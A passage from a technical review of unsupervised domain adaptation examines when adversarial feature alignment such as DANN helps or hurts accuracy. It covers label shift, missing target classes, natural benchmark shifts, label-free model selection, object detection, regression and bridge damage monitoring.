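| Knife | 17.9 | 29.5 | 42.9 | 79.6 |
| Motorcycle | 79.7 | 65.1 | 85.9 | 84.7 |
| Person | 31.2 | 28.6 | 53.1 | 76.9 |
| Plant | 81.0 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 88.6 |
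| Skateboard | 26.5 | 54.6 | 36.3 | 40.3 |
| Train | 73.5 | 82.8 | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| Truck | 8.5 | 7.8 | 20.7 | 25.8 |
| Mean | 52.4 | 57.4 | 61.1 | 71.9 |

DANN gains a total of 121.7 points in seven classes and loses 61.8 in the other five, which raises the mean over all twelve by five points. The unadapted network would be much better for someone who mostly needs to recognize plants and cars.

These figures are consistent with at least three explanations for the losses. Alignment may have blurred the features that distinguish plants, or it may have kept them distinct but moved them into a region where the source has another class. The source-only model may also have labelled many other images as plants, which could have inflated its plant accuracy because that metric measures only the share of real plants labelled correctly. In that case, some of the fall from 81.0% to 51.9% could reflect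 a better-balanced classifier. Counting the other images labelled "plant" would test this third explanation, and a probe trained on target labels would help separate the first two.

DAN, which has no discriminator, lost even more accuracy than DANN on plants and cars, so such losses can occur without one. MCD improved on the source-only model in all twelve classes, although its features had a higher joint error than unadapted ones in the probe test on this dataset. Joint error can therefore rise without accuracy falling in any class.

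The DANN in this table was also poorly trained by later standards, since the Transfer-Learn re-run reached a mean of 79.5%. That mean doesn't show whether accuracy on plants recovered, because it could have stayed at 51.9% if the other eleven classes averaged 82.0%.

DANN consistently outperforms a source-only model on a larger set of tasks with shared classes, at least when researchers choose its settings using target labels. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) reports results for DomainNet126, a 126-class version of DomainNet, on all 12 transfers among clip art, paintings, photographs and sketches. DANN improved accuracy on every transfer, by 1.4 to 11.2 points, and raised the average from 50.3% to 57.2%. The gain was smallest from paintings to photographs, where the source-only model was most accurate. CDAN averaged about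 the same as DANN (57.3%), while MCC averaged 61.6% without directly aligning the domains.

### Classes missing from the target

In partial domain adaptation, the source has classes that the target lacks. Xu and colleagues tested this on Office-Home by keeping all 65 classes in the source and only the first 25, in alphabetical order, in the target. Average accuracy was 53.7% for the source-only model, 47.4% for DANN and 71.8% for SAFN, which lengthens features and has no discriminator. DANN did worse than the source-only model on 10 of the 12 transfers, and the two exceptions both had clip art as the target. Its accuracy from photographs to product pictures was 46.5%, against 70.4% without adaptation. DANN beat the source-only model on every transfer when both domains had all 65 classes.

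The reason is the same as for label shift, in an extreme form. If the 65 classes were equally common, 62% of the source images would belong to classes that don't occur in the target. The discriminator can tell the domains apart as long as no target features lie near the features of those images, so the reversed gradient pushes target features towards them. With perfect alignment and no source error, the classifier would assign 62% of the target images to absent classes, so target accuracy could be at most 38%.

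Partial adversarial domain adaptation (PADA) gives less weight during alignment to source classes that seem to be missing. It averaged 62.1%, which supports the explanation, although PADA's figures average over ten crops of each image and DANN's apparently don't.

Missing target classes don't always make DANN worse than a source-only model. With six of the twelve VisDA-2017 classes in the target, DANN scored 51.0% and the source-only model 45.3%. The gap between synthetic and real images in VisDA-2017 is so large that even a crude alignment could help.

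Xu and colleagues also asked whether adaptation helped more than labelling a few target images. They compared each method with a network trained on a labelled share of the target data (5% for Office-Home and 1% for VisDA-2017), and measured how much accuracy fell when the extra source classes were present. They reported differences in accuracy, which the table converts back into percentages.

| Transfer | Few target labels | DANN, matching classes | DANN, extra source classes | SAFN, extra source classes |
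|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art to photographs | 73.7 | 90.9 | 69.0 | 83.3 |
| Clip art to photographs | 73.7 | 84.6 | 45.2 | 79.1 |
| Product pictures to photographs | 73.7 | 88.2 | 68.7 | 82.1 |
| Synthetic to real (VisDA-2017) | 91.3 | 77.7 | 51.0 | 70.7 |

The two DANN columns are the most useful because they use the same method and the same target images. Adding source classes with no counterpart in the target lowered DANN's accuracy by 20 to 39 points. On the three Office-Home tasks, DANN had clearly outperformed labelling 5% of the target, but it did worse than that once the extra classes were added. Alignment may not explain the whole drop, since any classifier makes more mistakes with 65 options than with 25. But SAFN lost only about 8 points on the same tasks, so most of DANN's loss was avoidable. On VisDA-2017, labelling 1% of the real images beat every method tested, with or without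 the extra classes.

### Different class shares

When the domains share their classes but in different proportions, perfect alignment forces some error. Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect in DANN's training curves on three digit datasets with different class proportions: MNIST, USPS and Street View House Numbers. They converted all images to 16 by 16 greyscale so that one small network could process them.

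On all four transfers plotted, target accuracy rose rapidly in fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training images kept rising. A practitioner without target labels would see only the source accuracy and have no reason to stop training.

A follow-up made the class shares more unequal by removing 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and adapting to the full USPS collection. If all ten digits were originally equally common, digits 0 to 4 would make up 23% of the source and 50% of the target, so perfect alignment would force a joint error of at least 0.27. A second version kept only zeros and ones, with 70% of the source zeros removed. The decline was stronger in both cases and much larger than the variation between five random seeds.

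This is what the theory predicts, but the follow-up also used more powerful networks, so the class shares weren't the only change. A network can also get worse on the target by overfitting the source. Plotting the same curves with the alignment term switched off would have separated the effect of alignment from that of overfitting. The reweighting experiments of Tachet des Combes and colleagues are better evidence that label shift harms DANN, because correcting the class shares in the adversarial loss alone recovered most of the lost accuracy.

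In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) tested label shift on a much larger scale. They took 56 pairs of source and target domains from 14 datasets of images, text and tables. For each pair, they left the source unchanged and resampled the target to create five versions, one with the original class proportions and four with increasingly severe shifts. Two random draws of each version gave 560 pairs, on which they trained more than 30,000 models. They chose when to stop training using held-out source data, without target labels.

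With the original shares or a mild shift, the 13 methods often beat the source-only model. Under severe shift, nearly all of them fell below it, including alignment methods, methods that train on their own predictions, and methods that adjust a few weights at test time. The exception was Noisy Student, which trains a complete model on the source before using its predictions to train the next one.

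Two simple corrections repaired most of the damage. The first balances the classes before every pass through the data, using true labels in the source and the model's predictions in the target. If the target is 90% mugs and 10% staplers, and the classifier is right 90% of the time on each, then 99% of the images it labels as mugs are mugs, but only half of those it labels as staplers are staplers. Drawing equally from the two predicted groups gives a target with 74% mugs, which reduces the forced joint error against a balanced source from 0.40 to 0.24. The error falls further if the classifier improves.

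The second correction, applied after training, multiplies each class probability by the estimated share of that class in the target and rescales the results to sum to one. If the classifier gives an image 60% for "mug" and 40% for "stapler", but staplers make up 90% of the target, the corrected probability of "stapler" is 86%.

Together, the corrections often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points under large shifts and changed it by less than half a point when there was no shift. They also did much better than the reweighted versions of DANN and CDAN proposed by Tachet des Combes and colleagues, which improved on the plain versions but often fell below the source-only model under severe shift. With the corrections, the best overall choices were FixMatch (which trains on its own confident predictions) for images, CDAN for tables, and the source-only model for text.

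On images, models aligned to the target also estimated its class shares better than source-only models did, which made the second correction more effective. On text, the source-only estimates were often slightly better.

### Natural shifts

The standard image benchmarks mostly compare photographs with drawings, product pictures or computer graphics. WILDS is a collection of datasets whose domains differ for practical reasons, such as a new hospital, country or camera. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added unlabelled data to eight of these datasets and ran DANN on six. They chose hyperparameters using labelled data from a separate validation domain, such as another hospital.

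The table shows performance on new domains, with performance on held-out source data in brackets where it was measured. Higher is better in every row.

| Dataset and measure | Source-only | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photos, macro F1 | 32.2 (47.0) | 31.9 (48.5) |
| Land use in satellite images, accuracy in the worst region | 34.8 (60.6) | 34.6 (57.9) |
| Tumours in tissue slides (Camelyon17), accuracy | 82.0 (90.6) | 68.4 (86.9) |
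| Wealth from satellite images, correlation | 0.49 (0.66) | 0.33 (0.50) |
| Activity of molecules, average precision | 28.3 | 20.4 |
| Star ratings of reviews, accuracy for the 10th-percentile user | 54.2 (72.0) | 53.3 (71.7) |

DANN didn't beat the source-only model on any of the six benchmarks. On camera traps and land use, the differences are within the noise, and the camera-trap test was hard because the unlabelled photos came from different cameras than the target photos. DANN did much worse on tissue slides, wealth and molecules. The size of the drop on tissue slides is uncertain because results vary a lot between random seeds, with standard deviations of 7.4 points for the source-only model and 9.2 for DANN.

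The code seems to work, since the same DANN beat the source-only model on transfer from photographs to sketches in DomainNet. CORAL, which matches feature means and covariances without a discriminator, also did worse than the source-only model on all six datasets, but it lost less than DANN on tissue slides (4.1 points against 13.6) and molecules (1.7 against 7.9).

A fall in accuracy can have at least three causes: the features may have lost class information, target classes may have been matched to the wrong source classes, or the adversarial training may have been unstable. Source performance helps narrow these down, because wrong matches alone don't reduce it, as in the sliding example. On the wealth task, DANN's correlation fell by 0.16 on both held-out source data and new countries, so something must have damaged learning in general. On the tissue slides, accuracy fell by 3.7 points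 on the source and 13.6 on the target, so wrong matches could explain some of the extra loss on the target. Distinguishing lost information from unstable training would require probes on the frozen features and training curves for each seed, which accuracy tables don't include.

Much of the improvement came from altering the training images. Random changes to their colour and shape raised the source-only model's accuracy on the tissue slides from 70.8% to 82.0%. Some of these changes resemble the differences in staining between hospitals, so they train the network to ignore the stain without forcing source and target features to match.

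### Features that transfer without being invariant

Pretraining with SwAV reached 91.4% on the same tissue slides. SwAV is a contrastive method that pulls together the representations of altered versions of the same image and pushes apart those of different images. It uses no labels and no loss term to align the domains.

Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Connect, Not Collapse*, investigated why this helps. They pretrained networks on unlabelled source and target images together, then fine-tuned them on source labels. All methods in the comparison used the same image augmentations and started without ImageNet weights. The pretraining method was SwAV, except in the last row, which used the similar SimCLR.

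| Dataset | Source-only | DANN | Contrastive pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, 40 classes | 37.7 | 45.8 | 44.9 |
| Living-17 | 63.3 | 71.3 | 75.1 |
| Entity-30 | 52.5 | 57.5 | 62.0 |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 57.4 | 55.2 | 75.4 |

The pretrained SwAV features were easier to tell apart by domain than DANN's. For images of one class from two DomainNet domains, a classifier got the domain wrong 8% of the time on SwAV features and 14% on DANN features, which correspond to A-distances of about 1.7 and 1.45. The SwAV features still transferred as well as DANN's or better, although a larger A-distance is usually taken to mean lower transferability.

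A small example by Shen and colleagues shows how this can happen. It has four kinds of image: clock sketches, butterfly sketches, clock photos and butterfly photos. Only the sketches have labels. Contrastive pretraining links two kinds of image more strongly when alterations such as cropping and recolouring make them look alike more often. Suppose the link has strength 4 within one kind, 2 between kinds that differ only in class or only in domain, and 1 between kinds that differ in both.

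Pretraining keeps the directions along which strongly linked images have similar values. One such direction separates clocks from butterflies, and another separates sketches from photos. A third, mixed direction puts clock sketches and butterfly photos on one side and butterfly sketches and clock photos on the other. Apart from the constant direction, which is the same for all images, the strengths of these directions are the eigenvalues of the table of links:

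$$\text{class: }4-2+2-1=3,\qquad \text{domain: }4+2-2-1=3,\qquad \text{mixed: }4-2-2+1=1.$$

The mixed direction can mislead a classifier trained on sketches, because it separates the classes in sketches as well as the class direction does but reverses them in photos. A network that can keep only the three strongest directions drops the mixed one. A classifier trained on sketches then uses the class direction and also labels photos correctly, even though the domain direction perfectly separates photos from sketches.

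In SwAV's features, the weights of linear classifiers for class and for domain were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity below 0.02. Classifiers trained for the same class in the two domains had an average cosine similarity of 0.40 on Living-17 and 0.19 on DomainNet, so the class directions matched only in part.

Some overlap between the domains is still necessary. When Shen and colleagues pretrained only on images whose domain was obvious to a classifier, target accuracy was 4 to 16 points lower than with random subsets of the same size. The ambiguous images seem to link the two domains.

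This is good evidence that transfer doesn't require invariant features, but it doesn't show that DANN had lost class information. On DomainNet, pairs of classes within a domain were slightly easier to tell apart in DANN's features (5.7% error) than in SwAV's (7.0%). On Living-17, SwAV's features had the lower error (2.1%, compared with 3.4% for DANN's). Contrastive pretraining also doesn't always help. In tests by Sagawa and colleagues, SwAV scored below the source-only model on the camera traps and the wealth task.

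### What stronger pretrained models change

Adaptation has less room to improve newer networks, which are more accurate on the target domain without it. *UDA-Bench* (Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker, 2024) compared ResNet-50 with four later architectures of similar size, all pretrained on the same ImageNet images. Without adaptation, ResNet-50 scored 44.9% on DomainNet's shift from photographs to clip art, and a Swin transformer scored 55.5%. The best published result for an adapted ResNet-50 was 54.5%, lower than the unadapted transformer's score.

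The best adaptation method raised accuracy over the source-only model by about nine points (20% in relative terms) with ResNet-50 and by about four points (7%) with Swin. Older methods often matched newer ones when both used the newer networks. The researchers kept each method's original settings, which its developers had mostly chosen for ResNet-50, so careful tuning might recover some of the difference.

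A better architecture reduces the loss from some kinds of shift more than others. On photographs of places, networks trained on American images lost 21.1 points on Asian ones with ResNet-50 and 20.6 with Swin. When the shift was from photographs to clip art, the loss was 37.0 points with ResNet-50 and 30.5 with Swin.

Models pretrained on images with text have raised accuracy much further. *COSMO*, which adapts without source data and uses CLIP for guidance, reached 88.4% on Office-Home and 92.0% on VisDA-2017 with CLIP's ViT-B/16 version. Re-runs of DANN on older networks had scored 65.2% and 79.5%. *COSMO* also beat the strongest methods that used both the same CLIP model and source data, by 1.3 and 1.1 points. High accuracy on these benchmarks evidently no longer requires comparing source and target features directly. But most of the gain over DANN probably comes from CLIP, and the result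 doesn't show how a discriminator would affect CLIP's features.

#### Text and tables

*Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* comes closer to that question, but for text. It used labelled product and restaurant reviews as the source, and film reviews (SST-2) and financial news as the targets. The language models were kept frozen. They were FinBERT, which was pretrained on financial text, and general models of three sizes from the Qwen3 family. The scores are macro F1, which combines precision and recall for positive and negative texts separately, then averages the two results.

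| Frozen model | Film reviews, no adaptation | Film reviews, DANN | Financial news, no adaptation | Financial news, DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 0.878 | 0.877 | 0.309 | 0.389 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.928 | 0.910 | 0.632 | 0.708 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.918 | 0.919 | 0.421 | 0.428 |
| FinBERT | 0.856 | 0.848 | 0.902 | 0.796 |

The paper concludes that alignment improves performance when pretraining didn't cover the target domain and hurts it when pretraining did. This is plausible, and FinBERT's drop in performance is what one would expect if alignment removes useful detail. But the evidence is thin, because the financial test set has only 93 sentences and all but the 8-billion-parameter results come from a single run.

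The smallest model's gain is also less meaningful than it seems. Since 61% of the financial sentences are positive, always answering "positive" would score 0.38, and DANN alone barely beat that. Adding a second alignment loss raised the score to 0.637, which is a real improvement if repeated runs confirm it.

Label shift could explain part of FinBERT's loss. About 49% of the source reviews are positive, so perfect alignment with the financial news would force a joint error of 0.12. A contrastive loss on source labels, which isn't designed to match the domains, raised FinBERT's score to 0.978.

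*MASH-Bench* (2026) tests classifiers of mass-shooting risk on tables from a data source left out of training. On the hardest source, a standard tree-based classifier found none of the cases in the highest risk category, while DANN found 28% on average. DANN also ranked the cases better. But false positives dominated its output, and a model can find every high-risk case by putting all cases in that category. The two classifiers differ in model type as well as adaptation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of alignment.

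### Choosing settings without target labels

Most published gains assume access to information that a real user wouldn't have. Musgrave and colleagues examined 49 conference papers and found official code for 35. Of these 35 repositories, 33 used target labels in some form to select models. Six papers reported using one of three label-free methods, but the code for five of them used target labels, and the code for the sixth used a different method from the one reported.

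Choosing among saved versions of a model with target labels inflates the gain of any method whose accuracy fluctuates. Suppose DANN and a source-only model both average 80% on the target, but accuracy varies between saved versions with a standard deviation of 2 points for DANN and 0.5 for the source-only model. If the variation is normally distributed and independent, the best of 50 versions will be about 4.5 points above average for DANN and 1.1 points for the source-only model. Selecting the best version of each would then make DANN appear more than three points better, even though their average accuracies are equal.

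Using target labels to decide when to stop training can hide the harm from alignment. In the digit experiments of Zhao and colleagues, target accuracy rose early and then fell, so anyone who stopped at the peak would report only the gain. Garg and colleagues found that stopping with target labels instead of source labels changed accuracy by about 2 points on images and about 8 on tabular data.

Losses of this size can cancel DANN's advantage. In tests by Musgrave and colleagues, label-free selection reduced DANN's performance by more, on average, than DANN with the best settings had gained over the source-only model, although the two averages cover somewhat different tasks. *Three New Validators* also reports that selection using even the best label-free scores often yields adapted models that do worse than unadapted ones.

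Differences between code repositories distort comparisons further. Kalluri and colleagues switched off the adaptation losses in the original code of several methods, which should have left identical source-only models. Target accuracy still varied considerably, because one repository used a deeper classifier, another used stronger image augmentation, and another used ten crops per test image. Part of a method's published lead can therefore come from details unrelated to adaptation. *EmoPhone* (2026), a benchmark for detecting emotions from phones and wearable devices, avoids some of these differences by using the same basic network for DANN, CDAN and the other adaptation methods.

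Tuning with target labels is still legitimate if the aim is to learn what a method could achieve. Wilson and Cook describe such results as an upper bound. *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection* (2026), which applies the original DANN to chest X-rays, states that its figures don't estimate how well a deployed model would perform without target labels.

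Researchers have proposed many label-free scores. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) compares 15 of them on 10 algorithms, and *SKADA-Bench* (2024) applies several to images, text, biomedical data and tables, mainly with methods that don't train deep networks. But a score computed without target labels can miss the same failures as the training objective.

Saito, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Tune it the Right Way*, proposed a score based on how closely target images cluster. They convert each image's similarities to all the others into probabilities and take the entropy, which is high when an image has many near neighbours. Musgrave and colleagues point out that a network that maps every target image to a single cluster also gets a high score. In their experiments, the score seemed to fall as accuracy rose.

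Reverse validation, the indirect check Ganin and colleagues used to tune DANN on text, can miss a different kind of error. It trains a second model on the adapted model's target labels and tests it on the source. If the adapted model has swapped mugs and staplers in the target, the second model can learn the swap and reverse it on the source. The second model then scores perfectly, even though the adapted model gets every target image wrong.

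## Studies of detection, regression and monitoring

Most of the results so far come from networks that give each image a single label. Alignment may do more harm to a detector that draws boxes around cars, or a network that estimates the angle of a head, because the output also depends on position and size. Papers on such tasks often cite the 2019 finding that alignment reduces discriminability, but they rarely retest it. They mostly report task error, which rises whether the features have lost the relevant detail or kept it but mapped it to the wrong place.

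### Objects and background in detection

An object detector outputs boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN computes features over the whole image, proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. The usual metric is mean average precision (mAP), which combines precision and recall for each class and averages over the classes. A box normally counts as correct if it has the right class and its overlap with a true box is at least half the area the two cover together.

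Most of a street scene is road, sky and buildings. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a review of cross-domain detection, argues that this background dominates any alignment of whole images and pulls the features of the few objects towards it. The label-shift bound leads to a similar conclusion. If objects cover 10% of positions in source images and 30% in target images, and the features have the same distribution in both domains, then any classifier that separates objects from background has a joint error of at least 0.20.

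Results for DA-Faster, an early method that aligns both whole images and object regions, fit this argument. It raised mAP from 20.3 to 27.6 when adapting from clear to foggy street scenes. The foggy images are the same photographs with artificial fog, so objects cover the same area in both domains. mAP fell from 27.8 to 19.8 when adapting from photographs to clip art, where the composition differs too, and 17 of the 20 classes got worse. The style also changes much more in clip art, so composition may not be the main cause. Another method, SWDA, reached 36.4 on clip art with only a weak alignment of whole images, so aligning whole images doesn't always reduce accuracy.

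### Weighting regions, images and objects

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2020), a different group from the one behind BSP, tried to align only what transfers well in *Harmonizing Transferability and Discriminability for Adapting Object Detectors*. Their detector, HTCN, first uses an image-translation network to make foggy copies of clear scenes and clear copies of foggy ones. It then weights the features of whole images by $1+v$ and those of regions within an image by $2-v$, where $v$ is the entropy of a discriminator's output and is high when the discriminator can't distinguish the domains.

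These two rules treat the discriminator's uncertainty in opposite ways. With entropy in bits, an image that the discriminator can't assign to either domain gets the highest weight, 2, while a region that it can't assign gets the lowest, 1. The paper still describes both the favoured images and regions as more transferable. In its pictures, the region weights highlight buildings, traffic signs and the edges of cars and people. The weights may therefore help by emphasizing detailed regions over plain ones, whether or not the detailed regions transfer well.

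HTCN also aligns the features of individual objects. It first multiplies them by features that describe the surrounding scene, much as CDAN multiplies features by class probabilities.

The table gives mAP on foggy scenes for versions of HTCN with parts removed. The last column leaves out the train class, whose scores vary far more between versions than those of most other classes.

| Version | All eight classes | Without trains |
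|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 20.3 | 22.8 |
| Complete HTCN | 39.8 | 39.6 |
| No region weights | 38.9 | 39.7 |
| No image weighting or translated images | 34.7 | 34.7 |
| No translated images | 37.5 | 37.6 |
| No object alignment | 36.6 | 38.7 |
| Object alignment without scene context | 35.4 | 35.9 |

The region weights, which are meant to protect local detail, add 0.9 points, and the whole gain comes from the train class. The last two rows are better evidence that alignment can do harm. Aligning object features without their context gave a lower mAP than not aligning them at all, and six of the eight classes got worse. The alignment could have matched objects to the wrong counterparts or erased the differences between them, but mAP can't show which happened.

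The complete HTCN came within half a point of 40.3, the paper's listed upper bound for this task. If alignment removed detail, little of it can have mattered for mAP here. Chaoqi Chen and colleagues say their method lowers the ideal joint error, but they didn't train a probe to check. The closest thing to a feature measurement in detection is still the steep spectrum that *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for One-stage Object Detector using Offsets to Bounding Box* found in aligned detectors.

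### Does alignment harm box position?

Deshmukh and colleagues object to feature alignment mainly because of its effect on bounding boxes. The classifier and the box regressor share the same features, so a change that helps one can harm the other. For example, a car's box depends on its apparent size, although its class does not. Alignment can also change which regions the detector proposes, and later stages can't recover objects that the proposals miss. If the proposals cover 70% of the target objects, even a perfect classifier can find at most 70% of them.

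These arguments are sound descriptions of what could go wrong, but the review also claims that most alignment methods "improve classification at the expense of localization". This claim is a conjecture, because the review presents no experiments of its own and says in the same sentence that researchers rarely measure or report the trade-off.

The standard score could hide such a loss. A box of the right size can be off by a third of its width and still reach the overlap threshold of 0.5, but by only about a twentieth at a threshold of 0.9. If HTCN classified objects better but placed boxes less accurately, its lead should have shrunk or reversed at strict thresholds. The HTCN paper reports a large lead over both the source-only detector and SWDA at thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. This is some evidence against the conjecture, although the score at each threshold still mixes class errors with box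 errors.

Deshmukh and colleagues propose separating the two by measuring the detector's classification accuracy when it receives the true boxes and its position error on the objects it finds. They also suggest measuring the share of target objects that the proposals cover, and using a scatter ratio or the margin of a linear probe to measure class separation. Comparing these measures for one detector with and without its alignment loss would test the claim directly.

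They also dispute applying the Ben-David bound to detectors, as HTCN's theoretical argument does. The bound concerns the average error on a fixed distribution of inputs, but mAP depends on how the detector ranks all its boxes, and the regions that reach the classifier change whenever the network changes.

### Feature scale in regression

In regression, the network predicts a quantity, so rescaling its features can change the prediction. Suppose the last layer is linear with no constant term, and alignment shrinks every target feature by a fifth. Class scores of 4 and 2 become 3.2 and 1.6, which leaves the predicted class the same, but a predicted head angle of 30 degrees becomes 24 degrees.

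In *Representation Subspace Distance for Domain Adaptation Regression* (2021), Chen, Wang and colleagues, the same four authors who had introduced BSP two years earlier, report that classification tolerates changes in feature scale while regression doesn't, and that aligning feature distributions alters the scale. Their method, RSD, therefore compares only the directions that source and target features span and ignores the strengths of those directions. It reduces the angles between the two sets of directions and adds a penalty that keeps them in matching order.

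In *DARE-GRAM*, Nejjar, Wang and Fink (2023) compared RSD with older methods and with their own on three datasets. The networks had to predict the size and position of simple shapes (dSprites), two rotation angles of a robot arm (MPI3D), and three angles of the head (Biwi). The table gives the absolute errors summed over these quantities, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, so lower is better.

| Method | dSprites | MPI3D | Biwi |
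|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 0.498 | 0.377 | 0.335 |
| AFN | 0.523 | 0.390 | 0.365 |
| DANN | 0.315 | 0.283 | 0.335 |
| RSD | 0.237 | 0.205 | 0.280 |
| DARE-GRAM | 0.164 | 0.160 | 0.260 |

AFN, which lengthens features, did worse than the source-only model on all three datasets, as expected from the scale argument. DANN's results are harder to reconcile with the idea that alignment impedes regression. It cut the error by 37% on dSprites and 25% on MPI3D and made no difference on Biwi, though methods designed for regression helped more.

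Changes in scale can't explain every failure of DANN in regression. In WILDS, DANN lowered the correlation between predicted and true wealth. Uniform shrinkage can't have caused that drop, because multiplying all predictions by the same positive factor leaves the correlation unchanged.

Nejjar, Frusque and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Guided Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Regression*, argue that aligning the entire feature space is less effective for regression because regression gives features less structure than classification, which sorts them into separate clusters. *Test-time Adaptation for Regression* (2024) reports that regression features occupy only a small subspace, and that simple alignment of all features can have no effect or make results worse. It adds that entropy minimization can't be used instead, because most regression networks output a number rather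 than class probabilities. Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Regressive Domain Adaptation for Unsupervised Keypoint Detection*, also warn that methods built for classification may fail at locating points in an image.

#### A counterpart of discriminability

For a predicted quantity $y$, the natural counterpart of class separation is how far the features move when $y$ changes, relative to how much they vary among images with the same $y$. For a single feature with average $\mu(y)$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this is

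$$J=\frac{(d\mu/dy)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

If the feature changes by 0.1 per degree of head rotation and $\sigma$ is 0.2, one image determines the angle to within about 2 degrees. If alignment halves the change per degree but leaves $\sigma$ unchanged, the uncertainty doubles to about 4 degrees, whereas halving both keeps it at about 2 degrees.

Uniform shrinkage therefore doesn't reduce discriminability in this sense, because a new regressor trained on target labels could undo a shrinkage of one fifth by multiplying its weights by 1.25. A regressor shared by both domains couldn't do this, so the shrinkage would raise the ideal joint error. The harm RSD is meant to prevent is closer to misplaced classes than to lost class information. None of the errors in the table comes from a regressor retrained on frozen features, so they don't show whether DANN also loses information about the quantity.

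### Angles, scale and inverse Gram matrices

DARE-GRAM starts from the formula for the best linear regressor. If $Z$ is the table of feature vectors and $Y$ holds the true values, ordinary least squares gives the weights

$$\hat\beta=(Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top Y.$$

The Gram matrix $Z^\top Z$ measures how strong the features are and how they vary together. The least-squares formula uses its inverse, so small differences in weak directions can have a large effect. Suppose the squared strengths along two directions are 100 and 0.04 in the source, and 100 and 0.01 in the target. The Gram matrices differ by only 0.03, but the inverse in the weak direction is 25 in the source and 100 in the target. Nejjar and colleagues conclude that close features can still require different regressors.

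The method drops the weakest directions because they make the inverse unstable. It then reduces the angles between corresponding columns of the two inverses and separately matches the strengths of the remaining directions.

The derivation is weaker than it looks. If $Y=Z\beta$ holds with the same $\beta$ in both domains, the formula gives that $\beta$ whatever the two Gram matrices are, because the difference between them cancels. Equal Gram matrices don't guarantee a shared regressor either. If the head angle increases along some direction in the source and decreases along it in the target, the matrices can be identical while the two regressors have opposite signs. A loss that ignores target labels can't detect this reversal, just as it can't detect that mugs and staplers have been swapped.

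Nejjar and colleagues also cite BSP in support of dropping the weakest directions, since both methods suppress the largest values. The 2019 BSP result does not support this step, because BSP penalizes the largest values in the features, while Nejjar and colleagues drop the largest values in the inverse, which are the smallest in the features.

The experiments are more convincing. These are the errors on two dSprites tasks, in which the target images have a background taken from the painting *The Scream*:

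| What the method aligns | From coloured shapes | From noisy backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (source-only) | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Whole distribution (DANN) | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Feature directions (RSD) | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Angles of the Gram matrix | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Angles of the inverse Gram matrix | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Scale only | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Angles of the inverse, and scale (DARE-GRAM) | 0.20 | 0.25 |

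If labels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, always predicting 0.5 would give a summed error of 0.75, so the source-only model in the first column does worse than a constant guess. Matching scale alone removes most of that model's error and does slightly better than RSD, which does not match scale. In the second column, matching scale alone helps little, and most of the gain comes from aligning the angles of the inverse. Scale mismatch therefore seems to be the main problem in the first task and a minor one in the second.

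Using the inverse matters, since aligning the angles of the ordinary Gram matrix barely helped in the first task. But this ablation covers only two synthetic tasks. It shows which statistics are worth matching but doesn't measure what DANN removes from the features.

### Hidden damage in bridges and buildings

Structural health monitoring uses sensors to look for damage in structures such as bridges. The domains can be a simulation and a real bridge, or the same bridge in winter and summer. In *Domain Adaptation in Structural Health Monitoring of Civil Infrastructure*, Zhang and Liang (2025) review 68 vibration-based studies and warn that with adversarial alignment "overly strong invariance may mask subtle damage indicators".

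Adversarial adaptation could plausibly hide damage to a bridge, because heat and cracks can both lower its natural frequencies. Suppose two of these frequencies are 3.00 and 9.00 Hz in winter, and summer heat lowers both by 3%. Because the frequencies differ by season, the reversed gradient pushes the feature extractor to ignore them, and a crack that lowers the first by 1% would go unnoticed. The ratio of the second frequency to the first would be a better feature, because it stays at 3.00 when the temperature changes but rises to 3.03 with the crack.

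Label shift adds to the risk because real monitoring data comes mostly from healthy structures. If half of the simulated source examples show damage but only 1% of the real measurements do, perfect alignment forces a joint error of at least 0.49.

The review gives no citation or measurement for its warning, and the temperature studies it describes report successes. Souza and colleagues studied concrete bridges between 10 and 36 °C and found that alignment raised the accuracy of damage detection from below 30% to above 90%. Accuracy below 30% on a yes-or-no question is worse than guessing, which suggests that temperature had moved many readings to the wrong side of the decision boundary and that alignment moved them back.

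These results don't refute the warning, because they come from a different kind of method. Zhang and Liang list 16 adversarial studies and classify none of them under environmental variation. The temperature studies match statistics such as means and covariances, or fit simple probability models, which constrains the features less than a trained discriminator does.

In medicine, DANN's poor results on the WILDS tissue slides show a drop in performance, but no study has measured a loss of information. Galstyan and colleagues saw class separability fall on such slides, but their network had no alignment term.

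A laboratory structure would allow a cleaner test, because engineers can add damage in known steps and control the temperature. They could train a DANN at several alignment weights, freeze each set of features, and use labelled target measurements to find the smallest damage that a probe can detect. If Zhang and Liang are right, this minimum should rise with the alignment weight, perhaps well before accuracy on severe damage starts to fall.
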